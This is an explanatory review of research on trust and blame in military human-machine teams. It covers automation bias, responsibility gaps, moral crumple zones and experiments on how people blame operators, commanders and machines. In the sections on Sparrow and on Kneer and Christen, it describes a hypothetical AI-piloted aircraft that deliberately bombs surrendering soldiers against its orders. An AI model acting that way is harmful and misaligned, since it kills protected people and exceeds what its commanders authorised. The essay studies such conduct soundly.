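# Trust and Blame in Military Human-Machine Teams

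## Trust, blame and the human-machine team

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more partly autonomous systems sharing a task. In armed forces, the task is often to find, identify and attack a target, and machines are doing more of it. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply such systems across the American military. The Straits Times' report on the speech, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, includes an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

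Anyone in a military human-machine team has to decide how far to depend on the machine. When the team kills the wrong people, others have to decide whether to blame the machine, its operator, the commander, the state that fielded it or the company that built it. Psychologists, engineers, lawyers and philosophers study these decisions, but they often use the same word for different things.

"Team" is a loaded word. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for people and machines that communicate as they pursue a shared objective, and ranks teaming above interaction through an interface. By this definition, a soldier and software that proposes targets, takes corrections and proposes again would be a team, while a soldier and a missile that flies to a fixed coordinate would hardly qualify.

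### Three kinds of system

Decision-support software analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a human then accepts or rejects. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, combines drone, satellite and other sensor data and flags possible targets. The human is in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack.

Incoming missiles leave air defence crews little time to approve each engagement, so a Patriot battery in automatic mode selects and engages them by itself. The crew is "on the loop", meaning that it supervises the system and can stop it.

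An autonomous weapon system is any weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, which leaves the human out of the loop. This definition is close to the wording of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the White House told the department in mid-2026 to review within 90 days. Russia's V2U attack drone, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, reportedly uses onboard sensors and AI to find, choose and attack targets even where jamming has cut the radio link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

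A weapon's technical capabilities do not alone determine the human's role in using it. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts the human back in the loop. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends on a choice to let the machine act as well as on its ability to do so. Armies can revise that choice. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, rewritten in April 2026, foresees a move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them under human monitoring. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

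These labels record whether a person could have intervened, but not whether that person had the time and information to do it well. That concern is behind the idea of "meaningful human control", which means that a person can understand, direct and stop a system well enough to answer for its effects.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives one of the most cited definitions of trust in machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions matter. A gunner who can confirm every reading himself, for example, has no need to trust the rangefinder. Many psychologists instead describe trust as a willingness to depend on someone or something when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake would have serious consequences,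 but both definitions treat trust as a state of mind.

Reliance is what a person does with a system's output. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention becomes action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a targeting aid and still ignore it because consulting it takes longer than the target will stay in view. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it. People can also rely on a machine more than their stated trust would suggest. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either. Trust questionnaires are therefore weak evidence of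 what respondents will do at a console.

People also expect different things from what they trust. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, asked 92 people to sort 41 words connected with trust into groups of their own making. The words formed five clusters (competent, reliable, ethical, transparent, benevolent) along two axes. Performance trust is the belief that a system is reliable and capable, and moral trust is the belief that it is sincere and ethical. Data from an earlier experiment with 798 participants, reported in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman, 2019), also best supported this two-part division. The MDMT questionnaire lets people answer "does not fit", and they do so more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items. Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on a machine,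 not trust it, because real trust requires a partner capable of good will. Everett and colleagues answer that people treat AI as something they can trust, whether or not they ought to.

The moral half of trust matters in war. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, imagines targeting software that dependably locates enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but takes no account of nearby civilians. Such software would merit performance trust but not moral trust. A system that strikes less dependably because its designers built in restraint might be the better one. He adds that a unit fighting a regular army may find an attack drone highly trustworthy while peacekeepers find the same drone deeply untrustworthy, because their missions differ. Everett and colleagues report that people strongly distrust autonomous weapons in military strikes largely because they see the weapons as less moral,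 so better accuracy alone might not change their minds.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See link excess trust to misuse and insufficient trust to disuse. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. A classifier that works well in open desert may do badly in a town, and an operator who trusts it equally in both places will then be wrong in one or the other.

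Automation bias is following a machine when it is wrong, or failing to act because it gave no alert. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the concern to the computer decision aids of the 1980s, whose users tended to accept advice even when it was plainly incorrect. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. It probably arises partly because people quickly lose trust in an algorithm once they see it fail, especially at a task they consider easy.

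### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how the two errors combine. A classifier labels 100 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 90 right. An operator reviews every label and can reverse it. She catches half of the 10 errors, which leaves 5, but wrongly reverses 5% of the 90 correct labels, which adds 4.5. On average the team makes 9.5 errors, compared with 10 if she accepted every label.

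Her review prevents a net half an error per 100 labels, and that gain disappears if she rejects more than about 5.6% of the correct labels. With a better classifier, the same behavior would add errors. If the classifier were right 95 times in 100, and she still caught half its errors and rejected 5% of its correct labels, she would let 2.5 errors through and add 4.75. The team would make 7.25 errors, compared with 5 if she accepted every label. To stay useful, she would have to overrule the better classifier less often or more selectively.

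Her rate of agreement would not show any of this. In the original case she accepts 90.5 labels in every 100. An operator who accepted the same number at random would make 17.6 errors on average, nearly twice as many as she does. The total number of errors also doesn't separate the two kinds. Labelling a civilian van military may get its passengers killed, while labelling a rocket launcher civilian leaves it free to fire, so an operator could make fewer errors overall and still kill more civilians.

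### Cause, blame and liability

"Responsibility" can mean causing something, having an obligation, being capable of moral decisions or deserving blame (Malle, 2021). Causal responsibility means only that an agent's act or omission contributed to a harm. Blame is a moral judgement against an agent for that harm. Legal liability means that a person or organisation must answer for the harm under the law, by punishment or payment. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may cause a death but deserve no blame, while the carmaker may owe compensation under strict product liability, which requires no proof of negligence.

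Under current American civil law, an AI system cannot be a defendant, bear fault or compensate anyone. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people apply that rule by giving 199 Americans, acting as mock jurors, civilian cases that included a fake kidnapping and a deletion of business data. The jurors divided fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, the company did not take over all of the AI's share, and the victim or the user ended with a larger one. Some of that is rescaling, since the remaining shares must grow when one party is removed, but in 26 of 95 verdicts the shift went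 beyond rescaling.

A civil jury differs greatly from a military inquiry, but the result still supports the concern behind the "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a human with little real control who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure.

### How people arrive at blame

The fullest psychological account of blame is the path model in *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014). The paper distinguishes blame, which is always directed at someone, from anger, which can be about the weather, and from judgements of wrongness, which are about acts. People also expect reasons for blame, though they accept "it's just wrong, I can't tell you why" as a judgement of an act.

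The path begins when an observer notices that an event has broken a norm. The observer then asks whether an agent caused it, because without an agent there may be distress but no one to blame. If an agent did cause it, the observer considers whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, the observer weighs the agent's reasons, which may justify the act or make it worse. If the harm was unintentional, the observer blames the agent only if the agent had both a duty to prevent it and the capacity to do so.

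A strike on the wrong vehicle illustrates the model. In the rain, decision-support software labels a van carrying a family as a rocket launcher. The operator has 20 seconds and one blurred image, and she approves the attack. Her commander had authorised the software for that district and set the time limit, although he had read a test report showing that it confused vans with launchers in rain.

| Question | Machine | Operator | Commander |
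|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event break a norm? | Yes, but the norm binds only an agent that can understand it | Yes | Yes |
| Did this agent cause it? | Yes, through the false label | Yes, by approving | Yes, less directly, through the authorisation and the time limit |
| Was it intentional? | No | She meant to hit a launcher and did not mean to kill a family | No |
| Should this agent have prevented it? | Doubtful that a machine can hold a duty | Yes, her approval exists for this purpose | Yes, and his rank strengthens the duty |
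| Could this agent have prevented it? | Not with that training and that image | Barely | Yes, by barring its use in rain |

On these facts, most of the blame falls on the commander and a little on the operator. The machine is also a cause of the deaths, but the model gives no good reason to blame it, although some of the mock jurors would probably do so anyway. If the operator had had ten minutes and live video, she could have prevented the deaths and would deserve more blame. Without the test report, the commander could not have foreseen the error, and the case would be closer to a responsibility gap, in which blame seems due for a harm but no one fairly deserves it.

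The evidence supports the model's ranking of parties by fault better than the shares of fault it assigns them. Nguyen and colleagues asked their jurors yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, duty and capacity. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more of the duty and capacity to prevent it received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. When jurors gave identical answers about two parties, the parties received similar shares in only 37% of pairs.

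Critics also doubt that judgements run only from cause to blame. Spellman argues in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that the two may feed each other, so an observer already set against the commander might come to see his 20-second limit as a larger cause. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that people blame identical reckless acts more harshly when the harm is severe, partly because they infer more carelessness from a worse result. The operator would probably have been blamed less for the same decision if the van had been empty.

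### Who does the judging

The operator, her fellow soldiers, the public and investigators can all follow the same steps in judging her blame and reach different conclusions, because they rely on different information and norms. The operator remembers the alternatives she had. Malle and colleagues cite research in which victims of severe accidents blamed themselves because they believed they could have prevented the outcome, and an operator may well do the same. Fellow soldiers know how little an operator can do in 20 seconds. They may also trust the equipment more because they are used to it. In a study that Lee and See cite, pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did. The public usually starts from the number of dead, which makes its judgment prone to the severity effect. Investigators can obtain logs and test reports that nobody else sees, and they have to justify their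 findings with evidence.

Each kind of study covers only part of trust and blame in these teams. Scenario experiments, in which people read and judge randomly varied versions of a story, can isolate which detail changes the blame, but the readers face no danger and the wording of the question affects their answers. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), for example, used sliders with a human employee at one end and an AI or a second employee at the other, so giving more responsibility to the AI meant giving less to the human. Separate ratings would let both rise. Opinion surveys measure stated trust and support across a population, and interviews with soldiers bring out their reasons, but neither shows how much people rely on a machine. Decision tasks with a machine adviser do show this and can count both kinds of error, but they usually take place in a laboratory.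 Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, most of them lab-based and of limited use for predicting real operations. Records of real incidents show whom armies and courts held to account, but they offer no comparison case in which the same crew had a different interface or more time.

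## Theories of who is to blame when a machine kills wrongly

The commander in the example of the misidentified van had read a test report that should have stopped him, so at least one person was clearly at fault. Philosophers and lawyers disagree most about deaths that nobody had reason to expect. The moral question of who deserves blame for such a death is separate from the factual question of who receives it. As Kneer and Christen (2023) point out in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, people may condemn someone who took every precaution or excuse someone who took none. Most of the theories concern deserved blame. They predict whom people will blame only if ordinary observers share their premises, which scenario experiments have since tested.

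### Machines that nobody controls

The term "responsibility gap" comes from a 2004 paper on machines that learn, Matthias's *The responsibility gap*. Matthias begins with ordinary devices. A manufacturer specifies how a device will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the result. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because nobody who lights a candle expects that or can prevent it. Responsibility follows control, and Matthias's argument applies this principle to machines that learn:

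1. A person is fairly responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among suitable alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own rules as they operate, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what they will do.
3. Some of these machines will cause harm that no person had enough control to prevent.
4. No person is fairly responsible for that harm.

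One of Matthias's cases is an imaginary Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed and how difficult each stretch was, then uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the choice of route depended on data the rover gathered after landing. Matthias argues that better statistics would not help assign responsibility, because even with a guarantee that 97% of lifts run close to their optimum, we would still not know who should answer for a lift that fails.

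The second premise is strongest for machines that keep learning in the field. An army can instead freeze a weapon's software before delivery and test it. Matthias notes that testers cannot read what a neural network has learned. They can still probe its behaviour, however, and the maker and the commander can act on a bad result. The responsibility gap then covers only errors that competent testing would have missed. Matthias also allows that a maker who fails to disclose a machine's dangers may be responsible for selling it.

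If observers reason as he does, they should blame people less as a machine becomes more independent, and eventually treat the harm as an accident. Society already shares the cost of accidents through taxes and insurance.

### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft under the direction of an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There was no targeting error and no confusion in its orders. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much or that the bombing would frighten other troops, but none that could justify the act. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should stand trial, and answers in five steps:

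1. A war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it has learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if his orders do not determine what the machine attacks.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer.
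5. Nobody can justly answer for the deaths, so using the weapon is unethical.

Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for deaths in war as a minimum of respect for the enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. He grants that an army could lock up or destroy a guilty machine, but doubts that a victim's family would accept this as punishment. If a machine could suffer in the way that punishment requires, armies would have to care about its death as they care about a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending it.

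Sparrow's closest comparison for autonomous weapons is child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but understand too little to bear the guilt themselves. He expects autonomous weapons to occupy the same middle ground. He adds that people tend to deny that this middle ground exists, by treating whatever falls there as either a mere instrument or a full moral agent. This suggests that observers will blame the commander or the machine even where neither deserves it.

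Sparrow argues that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem only for a time, because combat is getting faster and enemies can jam the link to the operator. Approval may not avoid it even now. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot has made the decision using information that someone or something else supplied. In *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a pilot attacks a convoy because accompanying sensor drones have assessed it as a military target, but the vehicles are full of refugees.

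### Can someone still be at fault?

Several critics reject the idea that a weapon makes decisions. Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that it only carries out targeting rules people gave it, even when they could not foresee the result. Gaeta similarly concludes in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024) that, in law, the attack is always the act of the weapon's user, even when the system fails and hits something the user did not intend. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, also disputes Sparrow's argument and concludes that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

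If a weapon is only a tool, Sparrow's middle ground disappears and the attack is the act of whoever used the weapon. But that does not settle whether the user is at fault. A gunner who fires a shell with a hidden defect has also carried out an attack, but few people would blame him for where the shell lands. The user of an autonomous weapon may be in the same position if nothing warned her of the error.

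A related reply is that commanders answer for the weapons they deploy. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, which he compares to long-range artillery, where an officer who orders a barrage accepts the risk that some shells will miss. He thinks the comparison weakens as weapons choose more of their own targets, because the officer then answers for choices he did not make. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that an officer could agree in advance to answer for those choices in exchange for the prestige of his office. This would ensure that someone answers for the deaths, and it might make officers more careful about what they deploy. But consent doesn't make a careful officer culpable, and punishing him would still mean punishing him for bad luck.

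Negligence and recklessness probably cover most of the remaining cases. Someone may have skipped a test, ignored a warning or sent a system built for open desert into a town. Heller adds that an operator who keeps using a weapon after seeing it behave unpredictably can hardly claim ignorance. Each known failure therefore makes it easier to blame someone for the next one. This argument does not cover the first error of a kind nobody had reason to expect.

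In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argues against closing even that gap by calling it reckless to build any machine that acts independently. He considers this unfair to designers whose machines behave in ways they could not reasonably have expected, and he notes that the law does not treat the makers of other useful but dangerous devices this way.

### What criminal law requires

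A war crime requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, though customary international law sometimes accepts recklessness, which means knowingly taking a risk. Heller explains that an honest mistake rules out all three mental states, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. A soldier who honestly mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for an enemy tank commits no war crime by firing at it.

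The law can therefore fail to convict people who clearly deserve blame. The commander who ignored the report about vans and launchers deserves blame, but he believed the system would usually hit launchers, so a court that required intent and knowledge might well acquit him.

A commander can also be convicted under the doctrine of command responsibility, which covers crimes he did not order if forces under his effective control committed them, he knew or should have known, and he failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies normally when a human operator uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime. If the weapon kills civilians through an error that no one foresaw, no subordinate has committed a crime for the commander to prevent or punish, and disciplining the software would be meaningless.

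Extending command responsibility to autonomous weapons risks unjust convictions. Danaher cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Americans executed after the Second World War for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about them. Many people consider that verdict unjust, and later versions of the doctrine were less strict. A strict rule would produce more convictions like his, but a lenient one would leave nobody to convict for some deaths.

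*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued that such obstacles could let programmers, manufacturers and military personnel all escape liability, leaving victims without retribution and future offenders without a deterrent. JURIST's *HRW concerned over accountability for fully autonomous weapons* (2015) quotes its claim that "neither criminal law nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability". This claim still allows for some convictions, since intentional misuse and many reckless deployments would remain punishable.

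Heller's main objection is that wars between human soldiers have the same responsibility gap. If wind blows a bomb aimed at a military base into a village, or a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions, civilians may die without anyone having committed a crime. He concludes that critics would have to show that autonomous weapons make such errors more often than people do.

Whether autonomous weapons leave a larger responsibility gap than human crews depends partly on whether one measures the gap by the number of wrongful attacks without a culprit or by their proportion. Suppose that human crews kill the wrong people in 40 of every 1,000 attacks and someone is culpable in 10 of those cases, while autonomous weapons do so in 20 of every 1,000 and someone is culpable in 2. The weapons leave fewer cases without a culprit (18 compared with 30), but those cases are a larger proportion of their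 wrongful attacks (90% compared with 75%). The weapons do better by Heller's test. The proportion matters more to Sparrow, who accepts that accidents happen in every war and objects to weapons whose victims *typically* have nobody to hold responsible.

Averages can also hide the worst cases. Gaeta cites the analyst Paul Scharre's warning that identical weapons will probably have the same software flaw, so a whole fleet could fail in the same way at once.

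### Liability without fault

States and makers can be liable without anyone being culpable. An ordinary negligence suit usually requires that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, which raises the same difficulty as before. Danaher argues that lawmakers can avoid it through strict liability, rules that make one party answer for another's acts, or public insurance funds. Gaeta considers a state unquestionably responsible under international law for what its forces' autonomous weapons do, including what their users did not intend. Otherwise, she argues, it would be almost impossible to establish that a state had broken the laws of war.

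These rules can provide compensation and a finding against the state, but they do not identify a person who did wrong. A family paid under a no-fault scheme may never learn whether anyone was careless. Elke Schwarz makes a related criticism in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, a 2026 essay in Ethics & International Affairs, arguing that work on responsible military AI has focused on legal compliance and left the moral gap unresolved.

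### The problem of many hands

Even when an error was foreseeable, it may be hard to find the person who should have foreseen it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this "problem of many hands" in computing in 1996. When an autonomous weapon makes an error, the possible culprits include the programmers, the manufacturer, the officials who reviewed and bought it, the officer who deployed it, the operator who supervised it and the politicians above them. Each did only part of the work and can blame somebody else. Unlike Matthias's gap, this problem does not require a machine that learns or behaves unpredictably, and can arise with a simple system that has a long supply chain.

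Heller replies that involving more people can also increase the chances of finding someone guilty. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know about this weakness, but the programmer who tested it did, so a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

Gaeta is more doubtful about convicting programmers. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and programmers usually work in peacetime, before anyone knows where an army will use the weapon. She notes that another lawyer, Marta Bo, disagrees, arguing that programmers keep some control over a weapon through its design.

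Heller's reply also requires one person to know enough. Suppose the programmer knows about the uniforms but not that police patrol the area, while the officer knows about the police but not about the uniforms. The organisation has all the information needed to prevent the deaths, but no individual does. Blame may then belong to whoever should have made sure the test results reached the officer. If nobody had that job, the fault lies with the leaders who organised the work. Observers who cannot follow such a chain may blame everyone a little, or blame the person who is easiest to identify.

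### The wish to punish

The arguments so far concern what people deserve. Danaher adds a claim about what observers want:

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people want to punish that agent or someone responsible for it.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. In many of these cases, neither the robots nor the people who made them will deserve punishment.
4. People will want to punish someone when there is nobody they can fairly punish.

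Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone for harm a robot caused, but no one is a fitting target. He focused on everyday robots rather than military ones, but his premises apply to weapons at least as well. Strict liability does not close the gap, because a state can pay compensation without satisfying the wish to punish.

A strict believer in deserved punishment could answer that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this but argues that the unsatisfied wish to punish is dangerous, because it may lead people to punish a scapegoat or to lose faith in courts that find no one guilty.

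The first premise is also open to dispute. Danaher relies on experiments in which people matched punishments to the seriousness of the wrong and the blameworthiness of the offender, even when they said they cared more about deterrence. Kneer and Christen consider the psychological evidence mixed and point to research that explains punishment by its social benefits. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) instead challenges the authority of retributive intuitions. If that challenge succeeds, it weakens the case for acting on the wish to punish, but people may still have the wish.

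Danaher expects people to look mainly to manufacturers and programmers, because punishing a machine would not satisfy them. He compares this to the public anger after the 2008 financial crisis, when many people wanted individual bankers to suffer, not just their companies to pay fines. But he concedes that people often treat machines as if they were human and sometimes blame robots. A company could exploit this by giving its robots human features, so that people wrongly direct their anger at the robots instead of the company.

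### The nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, starts from accidents and how people explained them afterwards. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, she argues, the operator can take the damage and protect the reputation of the technology:

1. Designers, managers, software and operators share control of the system.
2. Rules and custom still treat the operator as the person in charge.
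3. Makers and regulators present the automation as more reliable than people.
4. When the system fails, the operator receives more blame than her share of control would justify.

Aviation shows how rules can place the blame on the human operator. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Under certification rules, the autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover causes a crash, the autopilot has still met its standard, so under the rules only the pilot can have failed. Decision-support software could put a soldier in the same position. If the software is specified only to recommend targets, and the operator to verify them, every wrongful strike counts as the operator's failure to verify, even if she had 20 seconds and one blurred image.

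Elish's main cases are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, press coverage focused on operators' mistakes and gave less attention to the design of the controls or to known equipment problems. The operators had made real errors and deserved some blame, but Elish argues that they received too much. A few famous civilian accidents show that operators can be blamed excessively, but not how often, and a military inquiry may work differently.

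She also describes a case in which the manufacturer, rather than the operators, took most of the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses. Its operators could not see that anything was wrong, and the accidents became public only after long inquiries. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when a failure becomes public at once, when they had some sign of trouble, and when the machine worked as designed.

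### Competing predictions

- Blame falls on no one. Matthias's argument and Sparrow's imply this if observers accept their premises. People should blame every human less as the weapon becomes more independent, and treat deaths that nobody could have foreseen as accidents.
- Blame falls on the operator. Elish's argument implies this, above all where the operator formally approved the attack but had little time or information to judge it.
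- Blame falls on the machine. This follows if people deal with Sparrow's middle ground by treating the weapon as a moral agent. Blame should then rise with the weapon's apparent independence and human likeness, and some of it may come off the people around it.
- Blame falls on leaders and makers. This follows if people regard the weapon as a tool, hold commanders to what they deploy, or look for someone they can punish, as Danaher expects. It should be strongest where there is evidence that somebody ignored a warning.

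## Scenario experiments on blame after a military error

Scenario experiments can test these predictions by randomly assigning readers to different versions of a story. A difference in average blame should then come from the detail that varies, not from differences between the readers. This inference is weaker if the researchers have to exclude many more readers of one version than of another.

### A child near the target

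Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) ran three surveys in *AI in the Sky*. In the story, a missile strike on a terrorist compound would endanger a child's life, while cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. The versions differ in whether a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI makes the decision, and in whether that agent launches the missile or cancels the strike.

Only 72% of readers were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and only 51% about the drone. Those who were comfortable held the machines to the same standard as the pilot, and more than 80% said that the agent should launch. Readers blamed the pilot more for cancelling than for launching, as this standard would suggest, but they blamed the artificial agents about the same for either decision.

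Under the path model of blame, the difference could arise when readers weigh the reasons that might justify the act, since the agent acts intentionally in every version. Malle and his co-authors argue that people see the pilot as a soldier under orders, whose superiors' authority supports the strike. The pilot can appeal to that authority if she launches, but goes against it if she cancels. People less readily see a machine as part of a chain of command, so that authority neither excuses the machine for launching nor counts against it for cancelling.

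This is the authors' interpretation, and others are possible because the study lost more readers in some conditions than in others. Among people who read about the drone, 49% were not comfortable judging it, compared with 28% for the AI. The readers who remained were those most willing to treat a machine as morally answerable, and they may have differed in other ways from the people who judged the pilot. The result about norms has wider support. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021), a later review of research on life-and-death decisions, also concludes that many people will judge artificial agents morally and apply the same norms to them as to humans.

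In earlier experiments with civilian dilemmas, by contrast, people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. The chain of command could explain the reversal, because a bystander in a civilian dilemma has no superior officer. If so, a pilot risks her reputation more by holding fire than by firing, even when she holds fire to spare a child.

### The general who sent a robot

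Kneer and Christen used a case that nobody could defend, Sparrow's example of bombing soldiers who are trying to surrender, whereas reasonable people can defend either choice about the compound. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after removing those who failed an attention test, answered too fast or were not native speakers. In their story, two countries are at war and General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. In one version the pilot is Woods, an experienced human, and in the other it is EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

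Readers rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths. They rated the bombing about equally wrong in both versions but distributed the responsibility differently.

Woods received much higher ratings of moral responsibility than EMEX2. The gap was 1.22 standard deviations in Germany, 0.80 in Japan and 0.62 in the United States. A standard deviation measures how far individual ratings typically lie from the average, and researchers usually call a gap of 0.8 large. The AI's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale, although in Japan it was statistically indistinguishable from the midpoint, which is well above "not responsible at all". Sparrow had written that people typically baulk at the idea of a morally responsible robot, but these readers mostly did not.

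General Smith's ratings moved in the opposite direction, with readers in all three countries holding him 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations more responsible when he had sent the AI. American and German readers did not clearly hold him responsible for what Woods did, but they did for what EMEX2 did. Japanese readers held him responsible in both versions. One sentence in the paper's discussion says that people partly excuse a superior who works with an autonomous system. These ratings contradict that, although readers did hold Smith less responsible for sending the AI than they held Woods for dropping the bomb himself.

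The average rating for the pilot and the general together did not differ significantly between the versions, and it was above the midpoint in every country. This counts against the prediction that blame falls on no one. People who accepted Matthias's or Sparrow's premises would have given low ratings to both the general and the AI, but the participants did not give low ratings to either.

However, the experiment tests Sparrow's case better than Matthias's. The machine in the story deliberately commits a crime, while Matthias's rover falls into a hole through a mistake that nobody foresaw, which readers might be more willing to call an accident. With about 150 readers of each version, the study would also often miss a difference in the team's average smaller than a third of a standard deviation. Kneer and Christen read their results as support for Danaher's retribution gap, but they asked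 about responsibility, not punishment, so the wish to punish is an inference.

### How capable the machine seems

The EMEX2 story stated that the machine made its own decisions. Real accidents rarely come with such a statement, and *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2024) left the machine's part in the harm unclear. Its 282 readers first saw a description of an armed humanoid robot called ABTAC. In one version, the robot had better sensors, better recognition of people and objects, better navigation and tracking, and less human oversight than in the other. They then read a story in which soldiers raid a compound to capture or kill a terrorist. A commanding officer orders a technical operator to deploy the robot, and the robot fires its machine gun in circumstances that are "not fully clear". The soldiers find two men dead and a wounded girl, who later dies.

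Readers rated how morally responsible and blameworthy each party was for what happened to the girl, from 1 to 7. The more sophisticated robot averaged 3.53 and the less sophisticated one 2.95, a difference of a third of a standard deviation. The officer's average barely changed (5.02 and 5.03). The operator's average was 4.73 with the more sophisticated robot and 4.90 with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Readers therefore blamed the robot somewhat more when it seemed more capable, but they did not blame the humans measurably less. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more, so it may have missed a small reduction in blame for the humans.

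These readers placed even the better robot below the midpoint of the scale, whereas Kneer and Christen's readers placed EMEX2 above it. This is probably because EMEX2 filled the role of a pilot and chose to kill, while ABTAC went where an operator sent it and readers could suppose that it had malfunctioned. The questions were also worded differently, so the two averages are only roughly comparable.

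The word used for a device can have a similar effect. In two further experiments, with 145 and 143 people, Dawtry and Callan described accidents in 24 settings, including factories, hospitals and the military, and called the same device either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". When it was called a robot, readers attributed more agency to it, meaning the ability to plan, control itself and influence events. They also blamed it more, by 0.29 points in one experiment and 0.35 in the other. In the first of these experiments, readers also judged a manager who was responsible for safety, and the label did not change how much they blamed him. An army that calls a weapon autonomous may therefore slightly increase how much the public blames the weapon, without reducing how much the public blames its officers.

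People's ideas about the machine's mind probably explain part of this effect. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) asked 180 people about civilian incidents modelled on real ones, such as photo software that labelled a man's African American friends as gorillas. Participants who attributed more of a mind to the AI also held it more responsible. The survey could not show which judgement came first, so Joo ran experiments that gave the AI a name, a height, an age, a dog and a favourite film for some participants. Those participants blamed the AI more.

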